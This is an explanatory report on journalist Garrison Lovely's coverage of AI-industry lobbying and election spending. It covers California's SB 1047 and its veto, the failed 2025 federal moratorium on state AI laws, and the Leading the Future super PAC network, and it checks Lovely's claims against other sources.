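# Garrison Lovely on AI industry lobbying and super PAC spending

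## Garrison Lovely and the 2024 fight over California's AI safety bill

Garrison Lovely is a freelance journalist in Brooklyn who covers the money and politics behind artificial intelligence. Since 2024 he has followed how AI companies and their investors try to shape the laws that would govern them, first in California and later in Congress and in elections. He works from interviews, campaign finance records and companies' letters to lawmakers. He also argues for a position, often in the same article, so readers need to separate his own findings from other reporters' work and from his inferences.

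Lovely has written about AI for outlets including The New York Times, Nature, Bloomberg, MIT Technology Review, The Guardian and Jacobin, according to the about page of his newsletter, *Obsolete*. In an earlier version of that page, he described his subject as "the intersection of capitalism, geopolitics, and artificial intelligence." His book, also called *Obsolete*, came out in September 2026. According to its subtitle, it explains the industry's race to replace people "and How to Stop It." That month he also wrote a Guardian article urging an AI shutdown and an article for The Nation headlined "Freeze AI!" Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI safety law, called the book "a masterpiece" in a blurb.

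Lovely discloses that a grant from JueYan Zhang, through the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, partly supports the newsletter, and says he keeps full editorial independence. He doesn't give the amount or date of the grant. According to Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*, the fund pools money from several donors to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Lovely is also a former reporter in residence at the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization. The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten called him an effective altruist and "one of our few really committed socialists," in a passage reproduced on the wiki page *Garrison Lovely*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and many of its members see AI as a threat to human survival. Lovely's funder and the supporters of California's bill worried about the same dangers, which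 is a good reason to check his account of the bill against its text.

### Lobbying, election money and preemption

Lobbying is trying to persuade officials to pass, change or block a measure. Companies lobby through their own staff, hired firms and trade associations, which let a company fight a bill without signing anything itself. Disclosure filings show how much an organization spent but little of what its lobbyists told lawmakers. The trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying the California legislature in the first half of 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California’s AI Companion Bills*.

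A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Most of the money goes into advertisements for or against a candidate. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission.

A dark money group is a politically active nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. It can advertise on an issue in its own name or give to a super PAC, whose filings then list the nonprofit rather than its donors.

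Preemption is the power of Congress to override state laws with federal law. Congress can replace state rules with a national standard, or it can bar states from regulating a subject without setting a federal standard, as the industry's allies tried to do for AI in 2025. Neither kind of federal AI law existed in 2024, so companies that wanted the federal government to handle AI regulation had to defeat California's bill in Sacramento.

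### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered only developers of very large models. The final version covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power would cost at least $100 million at average cloud prices, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took on its own duties only if it used at least 3×10^25 operations to do so, at a cost above $10 million. A state agency could later revise the operation counts but not the dollar amounts.

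According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the bill essentially required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, defined as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Each developer had to write and follow a safety protocol, whose details it could choose, and publish a redacted copy. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut down any copy of the model under its control. The attorney general could sue once such a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. The bill also protected whistleblowers and proposed a public computing cluster for startups and academics.

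Wiener had softened the bill considerably by then. Earlier drafts required "reasonable assurance" of safety, let the attorney general sue over negligent practices before any harm occurred, made developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. He dropped all of these provisions in August 2024. Anthropic had asked for the removal of the power to sue before harm, and Brookings judged that this change significantly weakened the bill. Some of the opponents' criticisms were fair when applied to one draft but not the next, so it matters when they were made.

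### "Mask-off": the argument in The Nation

In *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024), published in The Nation on August 15, Lovely argued that industry leaders had asked for regulation until somebody tried to regulate them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned that advanced AI could mean "lights out for all of us." Goldman (2024) noted in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that Altman had also implored Congress for AI regulation at a hearing in May 2023. But Google and Meta opposed the California bill outright. So did TechNet, whose members included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. TechNet and other associations wrote that AI safety was already "appropriately being addressed at the federal level." OpenAI came out against the bill that week in The New York Times, arguing that serious AI risks were national security matters for the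 federal government.

Lovely gathered some of this himself. A Microsoft lobbyist told him that the company was neutral but preferred a national law, and a researcher at a top AI company wrote to him that safety colleagues "seem broadly supportive" of the bill. He relied on the Times for OpenAI's position and on Vox for safety groups' disappointment with Anthropic.

Some companies said they wanted one federal rule instead of fifty state ones, but Lovely argued that no federal rule was coming. Republicans had promised to block meaningful legislation and to reverse President Biden's executive order on AI, the source of the safety standards that the trade groups wanted everyone to wait for. Wiener too said he would prefer "one strong federal law," and noted that Congress had barely regulated technology in decades. This is a good argument that waiting for Washington meant having no rules, but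 it is weaker as proof of bad faith, because a company can sincerely prefer a federal rule. Lovely inferred bad faith from the companies' financial interests and cited no internal evidence of it.

The charge also fits some companies better than others. It fits OpenAI well, but Anthropic is a harder case. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that regulation of this kind was premature. The company then offered support if Wiener amended the bill, and after the amendments it wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs." Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed the bill in late August. Lovely reported both later developments.

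### How the opponents fought

Lovely said Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm with stakes in OpenAI and Facebook, ran the most coordinated and intense campaign against the bill. Its partners wrote open letters and op-eds. In The American Prospect on August 28, he relayed a Fast Company report that the firm had hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Governor Gavin Newsom, to press for a veto. Newsom had broken the state's COVID rules at Kinney's birthday party. Y Combinator, a startup accelerator, also hired a lobbyist with ties to Newsom, in its first formal lobbying effort in California. It circulated a letter in which more than 130 founders warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software."

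Meta focused on open models, whose internal workings anyone may download and modify. CalMatters reported that Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Wiener in June that the bill would deter innovation and discourage such releases. Meta argued that developers would hold models back for fear of liability for what other people did with them. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, said Meta would be fine but "AI start-ups will just die."

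Lovely's best original reporting from these weeks was about a poll. The California Chamber of Commerce had been promoting a survey in which a plurality opposed SB 1047, at first without publishing the full results, which Lovely obtained. Before asking for respondents' views, the pollster told them that the bill would make "small startup companies" pay perhaps tens of millions of dollars for failing to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats." Even so, only 46 percent opposed the bill, while 28 percent supported it. The Chamber replied that the question came directly from the bill's language, an odd defense given the bill's $100 million threshold. The Prospect later corrected the story's suggestion that an a16z partner had seen the data early.

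Polls on the other side were slanted too, since groups sympathetic to the bill commissioned or ran them. Lovely acknowledged this and relied on a September survey that one such group, the AI Policy Institute, had designed with an opponent of the bill. He cited its finding of 62 percent support. AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* also reports that when voters weighed both sides' arguments, 54 percent agreed more with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents, a less favorable result but still a wide lead. The bill was popular with people who heard it described fairly, though this kind of poll cannot show how many had heard of it before being surveyed.

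### Andreessen Horowitz's case, and its errors

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the fullest case against the bill in an August 2 letter to Wiener, signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The letter was about the bill as it stood before the August amendments, and is more careful than the firm's public campaign.

Ramaswamy's main worry was that the bill would come to cover smaller companies. He wrote that the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year, that many AI startups had raised well over $100 million, and that the new regulator could redefine covered models without restriction from 2027. Large companies, he argued, have "armies of lawyers" for audits and certifications, while startups pay outside counsel. He expected officers who had to swear to uncertain risks to list every conceivable one, making the reports uninformative. He also complained that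 auditors had no agreed benchmarks to apply.

He pointed out that the draft required developers to be able to shut down covered models without limiting this to models still in their hands, which nobody can promise for open models once the files are public. He also objected to a state regulating AI development. American law usually steps in when a product reaches consumers, he argued, not while engineers are developing it, and federal statutes already punish cyberattacks and bioweapons. A state law may also violate the Constitution if its burdens on interstate commerce clearly outweigh its local benefits.

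Several of the opponents' factual claims were wrong all the same:

| Claim | What the bill provided |
|---|---|
| Developers must certify that a model cannot cause harm | False. The draft asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty |
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | False. Perjury requires a willful statement that the speaker knows to be untrue, and the August amendments removed the penalty |
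| The bill covers fine-tuning at any cost | Brookings found that a16z had misread the definition of "developer"; the final text set a $10 million floor |
| The shutdown rule would kill open-source AI | Unclear until August, when Wiener limited the rule to models the developer controls |

Ramaswamy's letter also applied the wrong threshold. He wrote that at least three existing models, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1, already exceeded the 3×10^25 threshold. But that threshold applied to the extra computing power used to fine-tune a covered model. He compared it with the power used to train those three models from scratch, for which the threshold was more than three times higher.

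Lovely was right about most of this but too harsh about the shutdown rule. He wrote in The Nation that a16z's people had "brazenly lied," and he counted the open-source claim among their misstatements because Wiener said he never meant the rule to cover open models. Brookings found the wording ambiguous, since a June amendment had limited the rule for modified and copied models but left "a covered model" unqualified. *Lies and deception*, an article on Lovely's Substack, repeats the charge but acknowledges that critics such as Timothy Lee and Dean Ball had argued against the bill reasonably and in good faith. Its closing note lists Lovely as a co-writer, not the main author.

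### Pelosi's statement and the veto

By mid-August the bill was moving easily through the legislature, and its opponents turned to the governor. On August 15 eight California Democrats in Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren of Silicon Valley, asked Newsom to veto it. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, came out against the bill the next day. Lovely found no earlier case in her decades in Congress of her opposing a fellow Democrat's state bill. Her opposition made a veto politically easier for Newsom because she was the most senior figure in his state party. She also lent credibility to weaker sources by citing the congressional letter and an op-ed by the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, who had made the open-source claim in Fortune without mentioning that a16z backed her startup. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the members of Congress in its own letter.

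Lovely looked for motives behind the opposition. Using data from OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign money, he calculated that the letter's first three signers, Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, had received $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and software firms in trade groups that opposed the bill. About $1.5 million of that came from the software firms, and the totals include donations from employees. In The Guardian in October he described this as more than $4 million "from the industry," which is looser than his figures support. He also reported that Pelosi's husband held between $16 million and $80 million in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia stock and options. Her spokesperson replied that she "does not own any stocks" and has no part in the trades. Lovely also repeated speculation that Pelosi wanted to clear the way for her daughter Christine, who was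 likely to compete with Wiener for Pelosi's House seat. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a supporter's account, raises the same theory and labels it conspiratorial. None of this evidence shows that money or family changed anyone's position.

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to Bustamante, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he questioned whether cost and computing power were the right test and warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

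Lovely did not believe Newsom's explanation for the veto. In Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), he attributed it to an industry pressure campaign and argued that companies feared liability most but could not say so openly. In The Guardian he wrote that the "death knell probably came from" Pelosi. He was right to include "probably", since Newsom's stated reasons overlap only partly with a16z's. Both disliked rules that ignored how a model is used, but a16z complained that the bill would reach small developers, while Newsom complained that it left out small models. Newsom also signed narrower AI bills that season, including one, noted by Friedland (2024), that makes companies disclose information about their training data. He had shown his doubts in May, three months before Pelosi spoke, when he told an AI symposium that California could put itself in "a perilous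 position" if it overregulated.

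## The 2025 attempt to ban state AI laws

In May 2025, less than eight months after the SB 1047 veto, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's tax and spending package. Lovely published his main investigation of the moratorium, *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, in *Obsolete* in late June, days before the Senate voted. He compared the companies' requests to the White House and interviewed a tech lobbyist, a political consultant and a former Senate aide who were involved in the fight. All three opposed the moratorium or advised groups that did.

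### The House ban

The House version would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems." The last category covered any software whose scores or recommendations "materially influence or replace human decision making," so the ban reached well beyond chatbots. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide sympathetic to the proposal, explain that states could keep laws that mainly made AI easier to deploy and laws that treated AI like any comparable technology. For example, a general privacy law would survive, but a rule requiring impact assessments only from companies that use AI might not. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted more than 200 state laws that the provision would probably override.

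The House passed the package on May 22 by a single vote. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, but this was a budget reconciliation bill, which deals with spending, taxes and debt and needs only a simple majority. The Byrd Rule lets senators strike any provision that doesn't affect the budget, or whose effect on it is merely incidental to another aim, to stop the majority from passing unrelated policy this way. The Senate parliamentarian advises on which provisions break the rule, and keeping one that does takes 60 votes.

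A ban on state laws looked like an obvious violation. Supporters replied that the ban was part of a $500 million program to modernize government technology, and that a single national market would raise tax revenue. On June 3 a senator told colleagues that the ban had no impact on the budget and promised to formally object to it, according to the *Congressional Record* (2025).

### Ted Cruz's broadband condition

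Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, got around the problem by making compliance with the moratorium a condition of federal broadband funding. He added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for extending internet access to underserved areas, and renamed the ban a "temporary pause."

The parliamentarian approved this on June 21. Jason Van Beek, the former Senate aide, told Lovely that he "was shocked by the initial ruling." Vice President JD Vance and the Republican senator John Cornyn had also expected the provision to fail.

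Cruz described the condition as voluntary, since a state could turn down the new money. *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank opposed to the moratorium, showed that the wording was broader. The condition applied to money made available under "this section," meaning the section of federal law that created the whole program. The Commerce Department had already committed the original $42.45 billion to the states but had not paid most of it out. Under the draft, the department could cancel the grant of a state that kept enforcing its AI laws, then attach the moratorium when it awarded the money again. The think tank also noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws," which an optional program could hardly do.

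On June 26 Bloomberg reported that the parliamentarian had told Cruz the text might break the rules after all, and Cruz released a revision the next day. Lovely was too confident when he wrote that it "makes clear" that a state would risk its share of the larger pot only if it took some of the new money. The Center for American Progress thought the revision fixed nearly everything, but some doubt remained. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, wrote that their concerns still applied to the text of June 30. They thought a court would most likely read it as reaching all the BEAD money. They also thought it went beyond a condition on a grant, because private companies could sue to block state laws. Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, were still arguing about the larger pot that day, according to Broadband Breakfast (2025).

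### What a state would gain and risk

In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell put the new money at only 1.2 percent of the existing fund. Split evenly among fifty states, it would give each one $10 million, but a state that accepted it would put an average of about $850 million in existing grants at risk. Lovely worried that some states would accept without knowing this. Neither Cruz's fact sheet nor a letter to Republican governors from the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that backed the moratorium, mentioned that states could lose their existing grants.

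He expected Republican states to be the most tempted. Montana and New York were due similar amounts from BEAD, but by his figures the money equaled 22 percent of Montana's state budget and only 0.3 percent of New York's. Rich states could most easily refuse the money and keep their laws, while poorer and more rural states, which were less likely to regulate AI anyway, would give up the power to do so. This undercut a common conservative defense of the moratorium, that it would stop California and New York from imposing their values on other states. Lovely also cited the law professor Gabe Weil, who noted that in many states the governor alone could accept the money and bind later governments for years.

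The two percentages seem inconsistent. If the grants are similar in size, New York's budget would have to be more than seventy times Montana's, though New York has fewer than twenty times as many people. Lovely may have compared two different kinds of budget. Even with corrected figures, the grant would matter far more to Montana, so his point would stand. The example fits the earlier draft better than the June 27 revision, which was meant to let a state protect its old grant by declining the new one. Lovely acknowledged that the stakes of the new money alone were "far lower."

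### The Blackburn deal and the 99–1 vote

Democrats needed four Republicans to remove the provision. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Rand Paul and Josh Hawley had reportedly signed a letter asking for its removal, and two other Republicans had expressed concerns. On June 29, Blackburn made a deal with Cruz instead. They cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and people's names, likenesses and voices.

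The exemptions, including the one Blackburn had bargained for, covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. That night Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out in *The AI Moratorium* that the ELVIS Act, which protects recording artists in Blackburn's state of Tennessee, would probably fail this test because nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies.

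Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, while Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. Late on Monday she abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the provision. Cruz gave up and backed the amendment, which the Senate adopted 99 to 1 early on July 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no, according to Inside Privacy.

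The fight was closer than the vote count makes it look. Opponents had spent the previous week looking for a fourth Republican vote and worrying that Senate leaders would put the provision back in a final amendment. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, attributes the lopsided result to Republican leaders, who let everyone vote with the winners once they knew they had lost. The opposition was still unusually broad, including 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states.

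### Where the idea came from

Lovely traced the moratorium to Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank partly funded by Google and Amazon. Thierer proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024. He later said he had written none of the language Congress was considering, according to the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*.

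That December a bipartisan House task force suggested overriding state laws and setting a strong federal standard in their place. Its Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, said in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing." He then became one of the main House supporters of a moratorium that would have overridden state laws without setting a federal standard.

Van Beek told Lovely that the idea gained real momentum when the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Lovely went through the submissions:

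| Organization | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preemption, with a "purely voluntary" national framework |
| Meta | Preemption of state laws that conflict with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda" |
| Google | Preemption, with a national framework for frontier models focused on national security |
| a16z | A federal law overriding state restrictions on model development |
| TechNet | A moratorium on state laws about frontier model development "until national standards are adopted" |
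| Amazon | Complained of a "growing patchwork" but did not explicitly ask for preemption |
| Microsoft, Anthropic | Did not mention preemption |

This is Lovely's strongest evidence, because anyone can check it. The House passed a ban on nearly all AI-specific state laws, with no federal standard to follow, and none of these organizations had asked for that. TechNet came closest, but its proposed moratorium would have covered only frontier model development and ended once Congress acted.

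His account of who drove the provision is weaker. The lobbyist told him the moratorium was a "fluke" that came from a16z, not the large tech companies. The lobbyist described the firm as "less experienced" and willing to ask for exactly what it wanted, while the larger companies feared looking greedy. But a16z's submission asked for much less than the House ban. The consultant gave a somewhat different account, describing a coordinated effort by tech companies that already faced state bills and hoped to discourage more, and named Meta and a16z as the most aggressive opponents of state rules.

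The large companies were deeply involved, at least by the end. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called the measure the top priority for major companies including Microsoft and Meta. Lovely cited a Financial Times report that a lobbyist working for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta was pushing for it. Perhaps a16z made the boldest demand and the others joined in once it looked winnable. The lobbyist who blamed a16z did say that they had all wanted it. But Lovely doesn't name that lobbyist or their employer, so readers can't judge what reason the lobbyist had to blame a16z.

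Van Beek said on the record that a16z and other tech lobbyists were "certainly pushing" preemption. His two decades as a senior Senate aide make him a good witness on the parliamentarian's surprising ruling. His account of the industry's motives comes from an opponent, since he ran government affairs for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit that lobbied against the moratorium. Lovely disclosed this affiliation and asked OpenAI, Meta, Google, a16z, Amazon and TechNet for comment. None replied, so the companies' side of the story comes mostly from public statements.

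Meta also worked through American Edge, a dark money group to which it had given tens of millions of dollars. The group told Punchbowl News that it was spending at least $1 million on TV and online ads for the moratorium. Its recent ads featured American manufacturers, one of whom warned against letting China "get the upper hand." Lovely answered that China regulates AI much more strictly than the United States and was catching up anyway.

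Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, endorsed preemption on LinkedIn. Obsolete later recounted that he had organized a crypto super PAC. Anthropic's Dario Amodei broke with his peers in The New York Times. He sympathized with the wish for simpler rules but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" that would leave the country with "no national policy as a backstop." Anthropic nevertheless belonged to TechNet, which had asked for a narrower moratorium.

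### Do state AI laws conflict?

Supporters of the ban said that companies faced a "patchwork" of "conflicting" state laws. Lovely replied that the laws differ but seldom conflict, in the sense of one state requiring what another forbids. When he asked for examples on Twitter, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, answered that state legislation used 57 different definitions of AI. Lovely said that inconsistency isn't contradiction, and Chilson gave no example of two laws that a company couldn't obey at once.

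Lovely gave his own example of two state laws that nearly conflict. Colorado's AI law requires companies to keep hiring data so they can prove they didn't discriminate, while California's privacy law lets people have their data deleted. But California exempts data that another law requires a company to keep.

In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) support Lovely on the facts, finding that state AI laws had not caused the feared chaos. Forty-one states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, most of them narrow. For instance, 22 states restricted sexual imagery made with AI, and 17 dealt with political advertising. Only Colorado had imposed broad duties on developers. Frontier safety bills in California, New York and Michigan shared several important features, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025).

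The better argument for the moratorium was that differing state laws would be a burden even if they didn't contradict each other. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that a patchwork of state laws would be "very difficult to offer services under." Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, argued in *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation* (2025) that shifting state rules would probably hamper innovation and bring fewer benefits. Frazier and Thierer gave the example of two pending bills, New York's RAISE Act and one in Illinois, that would each require separate reports and outside audits. A company could comply with both, but it would have to pay for two sets of reports and audits, which would be hardest on small companies. AEI reported that Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had signed his state's AI law, also supported a pause because he thought a patchwork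 would leave consumers worse off.

Some of the case against state AI laws was exaggerated. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, Thierer warned of the "Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks" and cited more than 1,000 pending measures, but most bills never become law. The RAISE Act was also a poor example of a burden on startups, because it targeted developers of the most powerful models.

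Lovely's reply also has a weakness. He wrote that companies typically follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, but that would let one large state set policy for the whole country, which is what many conservatives were complaining about. Fu and Phillips-Robins thought this risk was mostly theoretical in 2025, because no other state had copied Colorado. They also thought model development was the area with the best case for one federal rule. Lovely showed that companies could obey all the existing laws, but not that compliance was cheap or would stay cheap as states passed more.

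### Had Congress done this before?

Lovely wrote that Congress "has never really" overridden state laws without replacing them with a federal regulation. Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote, more cautiously, that Congress does not typically do so. Their wording is safer because supporters of the moratorium had two real precedents.

One was the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services." Congress was loosening federal control of the same things and didn't want states to bring the old rules back. But airlines still had to follow federal safety rules, which Congress had made uniform two decades earlier. A comparable AI law would have left prices to the market and kept a national regulator in charge of safety, but AI had no such regulator in 2025.

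The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, on which Thierer modeled his proposal, is a closer precedent for a moratorium with no federal replacement. It stopped states and cities from taxing internet access and from imposing discriminatory taxes on online commerce, and Congress put no federal tax in their place. It was temporary at first, but Congress made it permanent in 2016. However, it covered only taxes, while the 2025 moratorium would have blocked state rules on safety, discrimination and deepfakes.

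Lovely's trucking example also weakens his argument. He wrote that Congress replaced state trucking laws with uniform regulations in 1994, but Frazier and Thierer describe that year's law as stopping states from regulating the economic side of trucking, much as the 1978 act had done for airlines. The moratorium was unprecedented in its breadth, but Congress had barred state rules in other industries without replacing them.

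The moratorium might also have faced a constitutional challenge. Under the anticommandeering doctrine, Congress may regulate people and companies but can't simply order states not to legislate. Fu and Phillips-Robins read the Supreme Court's decisions as requiring a federal scheme that regulates private conduct. Riggs argues in *Moratoria After Murphy* that Congress could still invalidate state AI laws through a moratorium. Cruz's version partly avoided the question because states could in theory refuse the money.

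### Lovely's conclusions and the defeat

Lovely concluded before the vote that the provision's progress showed "just how much Silicon Valley can override the preferences of the public" and of much of Trump's own coalition. The industry came very close to getting it passed, with help from the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, but failed when the public and members of that coalition objected loudly enough. Lovely's evidence shows that the industry could get an unpopular provision into a bill that Republicans badly wanted to pass, but not that it could keep the provision there.

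He also concluded that the push had made it harder for the industry to recruit Democrats against state bills, whether or not the moratorium passed. His evidence comes mainly from the consultant. Supporters of the RAISE Act had feared that New York's senators, Chuck Schumer and Kirsten Gillibrand, would press the governor to veto it, as Pelosi had done with SB 1047. Neither took a position, even privately, and the consultant attributed this to the moratorium's political toxicity. But members of Congress usually stay silent on state bills, and Pelosi's intervention was an exception. In November 2025 Senator Ed Markey urged Senate Democrats to "stand united" against another attempt, according to the Office of Senator Markey, but he had opposed the moratorium from the start. None of this evidence identifies a Democrat who had sided with the industry and then stopped.

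In an update to his article after the vote, Lovely called the result a "stunning defeat" and agreed with "an originator of the idea" that it was a major turning point in American technology policy. He noted that the moratorium had gone further than many of its supporters expected. In the R Street Institute's *Maga vs AI*, Thierer called the defeat "a major moment" and blamed a growing group of conservatives who distrusted technology.

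Transformer was less impressed. Blackburn accepted the deal when she believed it protected children and musicians, and left when she learned it probably didn't. Transformer bet that a moratorium limited to laws like SB 1047 would have passed. That is speculation, but it fits her behavior, and it suggests that the safety laws Lovely cared about most survived largely because the ban also threatened more popular ones. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee that wrote the original text, was already promising to try again, saying "We're still gonna work it."

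## The Leading the Future super PAC and its ties to OpenAI

In late August 2025, less than two months after the Senate struck the moratorium, Andreessen Horowitz and several allies launched Leading the Future (LTF), a network of super PACs and nonprofits that would support candidates friendly to the AI industry and oppose those who were not. LTF started with more than $100 million. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* reported at the time that the other founding backers were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; the AI company Perplexity; and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale.

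Two political operatives run LTF. Josh Vlasto previously worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, and Zac Moffatt is a former digital director for the Republican Mitt Romney. They told The Wall Street Journal that a "vast force" wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation," and that LTF would be the "counterforce." The group planned to back candidates of both parties, starting in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

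### Committees and donors

LTF has two sister super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. It also has a nonprofit arm, the dark money group Build American AI, which runs issue ads. Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, used to be a vice president at Targeted Victory, the Republican consulting firm that Moffatt co-founded, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that Build American AI planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising that emphasized regulating AI federally instead of state by state.

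Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave LTF $12.5 million in 2025, according to federal records cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting*. They gave the same amounts to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. Andreessen Horowitz and its co-founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, have given LTF $50 million. Half of that came in the first quarter of 2026, when they were its only donors, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. That quarter, LTF gave $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission, and $3 million to a state committee in Florida.

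By April 2026, LTF said its network had raised more than $140 million. That total may include pledges that haven't been paid. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation to an AI super PAC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Brockmans have paid only half of the $50 million LTF had said they would give. It is also partly unclear where the money goes. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites an Intercept analysis that found LTF had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. LTF did not respond to The Intercept.

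### Fairshake, the crypto model

LTF's founders modeled it on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC network that also employed Vlasto as its spokesman. Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $135 million in 2024. A person familiar with its approach told The New Yorker that it would help pro-crypto politicians, and "if you are anti we will tear you apart."

Many of Fairshake's ads never mentioned crypto. When Katie Porter, a California congresswoman and critic of the industry, ran for the Senate, Fairshake spent $10 million on ads against her. According to Astral Codex Ten, the ads accused her of mistreating her staff, because few voters cared about her views on crypto. She lost the primary, though according to the same post, nobody can prove that the ads were the reason. A super PAC of this kind can succeed without winning every race if it convinces other legislators that regulating the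 industry will hurt them politically. Alex Bores, LTF's first target, told Lapowsky in *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight* that he thought LTF had announced its campaign against him more than a year early to "scare anyone else from taking action."

Chris Lehane also connects the two networks. Lehane, a Democratic strategist who worked in the Clinton White House, helped create Fairshake and still sits on the board of Coinbase, one of the super PAC's main donors. He joined OpenAI in early 2024 and is now its chief global affairs officer.

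Lovely gives the wrong year for the crypto campaign. In a passage from his book that he quoted in September 2026, he wrote that Lehane organized the super PAC "during the 2022 midterms," but Lapowsky, Transformer and Quiroz-Gutierrez all place the campaign in 2024. The threat Lovely quotes in the same passage, that the industry would "end your career," also points to 2024, because the operative who made it was talking about Porter's Senate race. Lovely's comparison with LTF still holds despite the error.

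### Lovely's article of September 10, 2026

Lovely's main article on LTF, *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, appeared in *Obsolete*. He argued that OpenAI's leaders benefit from LTF's attacks on regulation while keeping the company formally separate from the super PAC. He quoted Theodore Schleifer of The New York Times, who explained that when an executive donates in a "personal capacity," a company can disown the gift or take credit for it, whichever is convenient.

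The article begins with LTF's tactics, citing reporting by the journalist Taylor Lorenz and by Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog. Lorenz reported in WIRED in May that marketing agencies acting on behalf of Build American AI were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's AI progress as a threat. Johnston had found a Build American AI contractor using AI-generated "journalists" to smear critics. LTF replied that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the contract.

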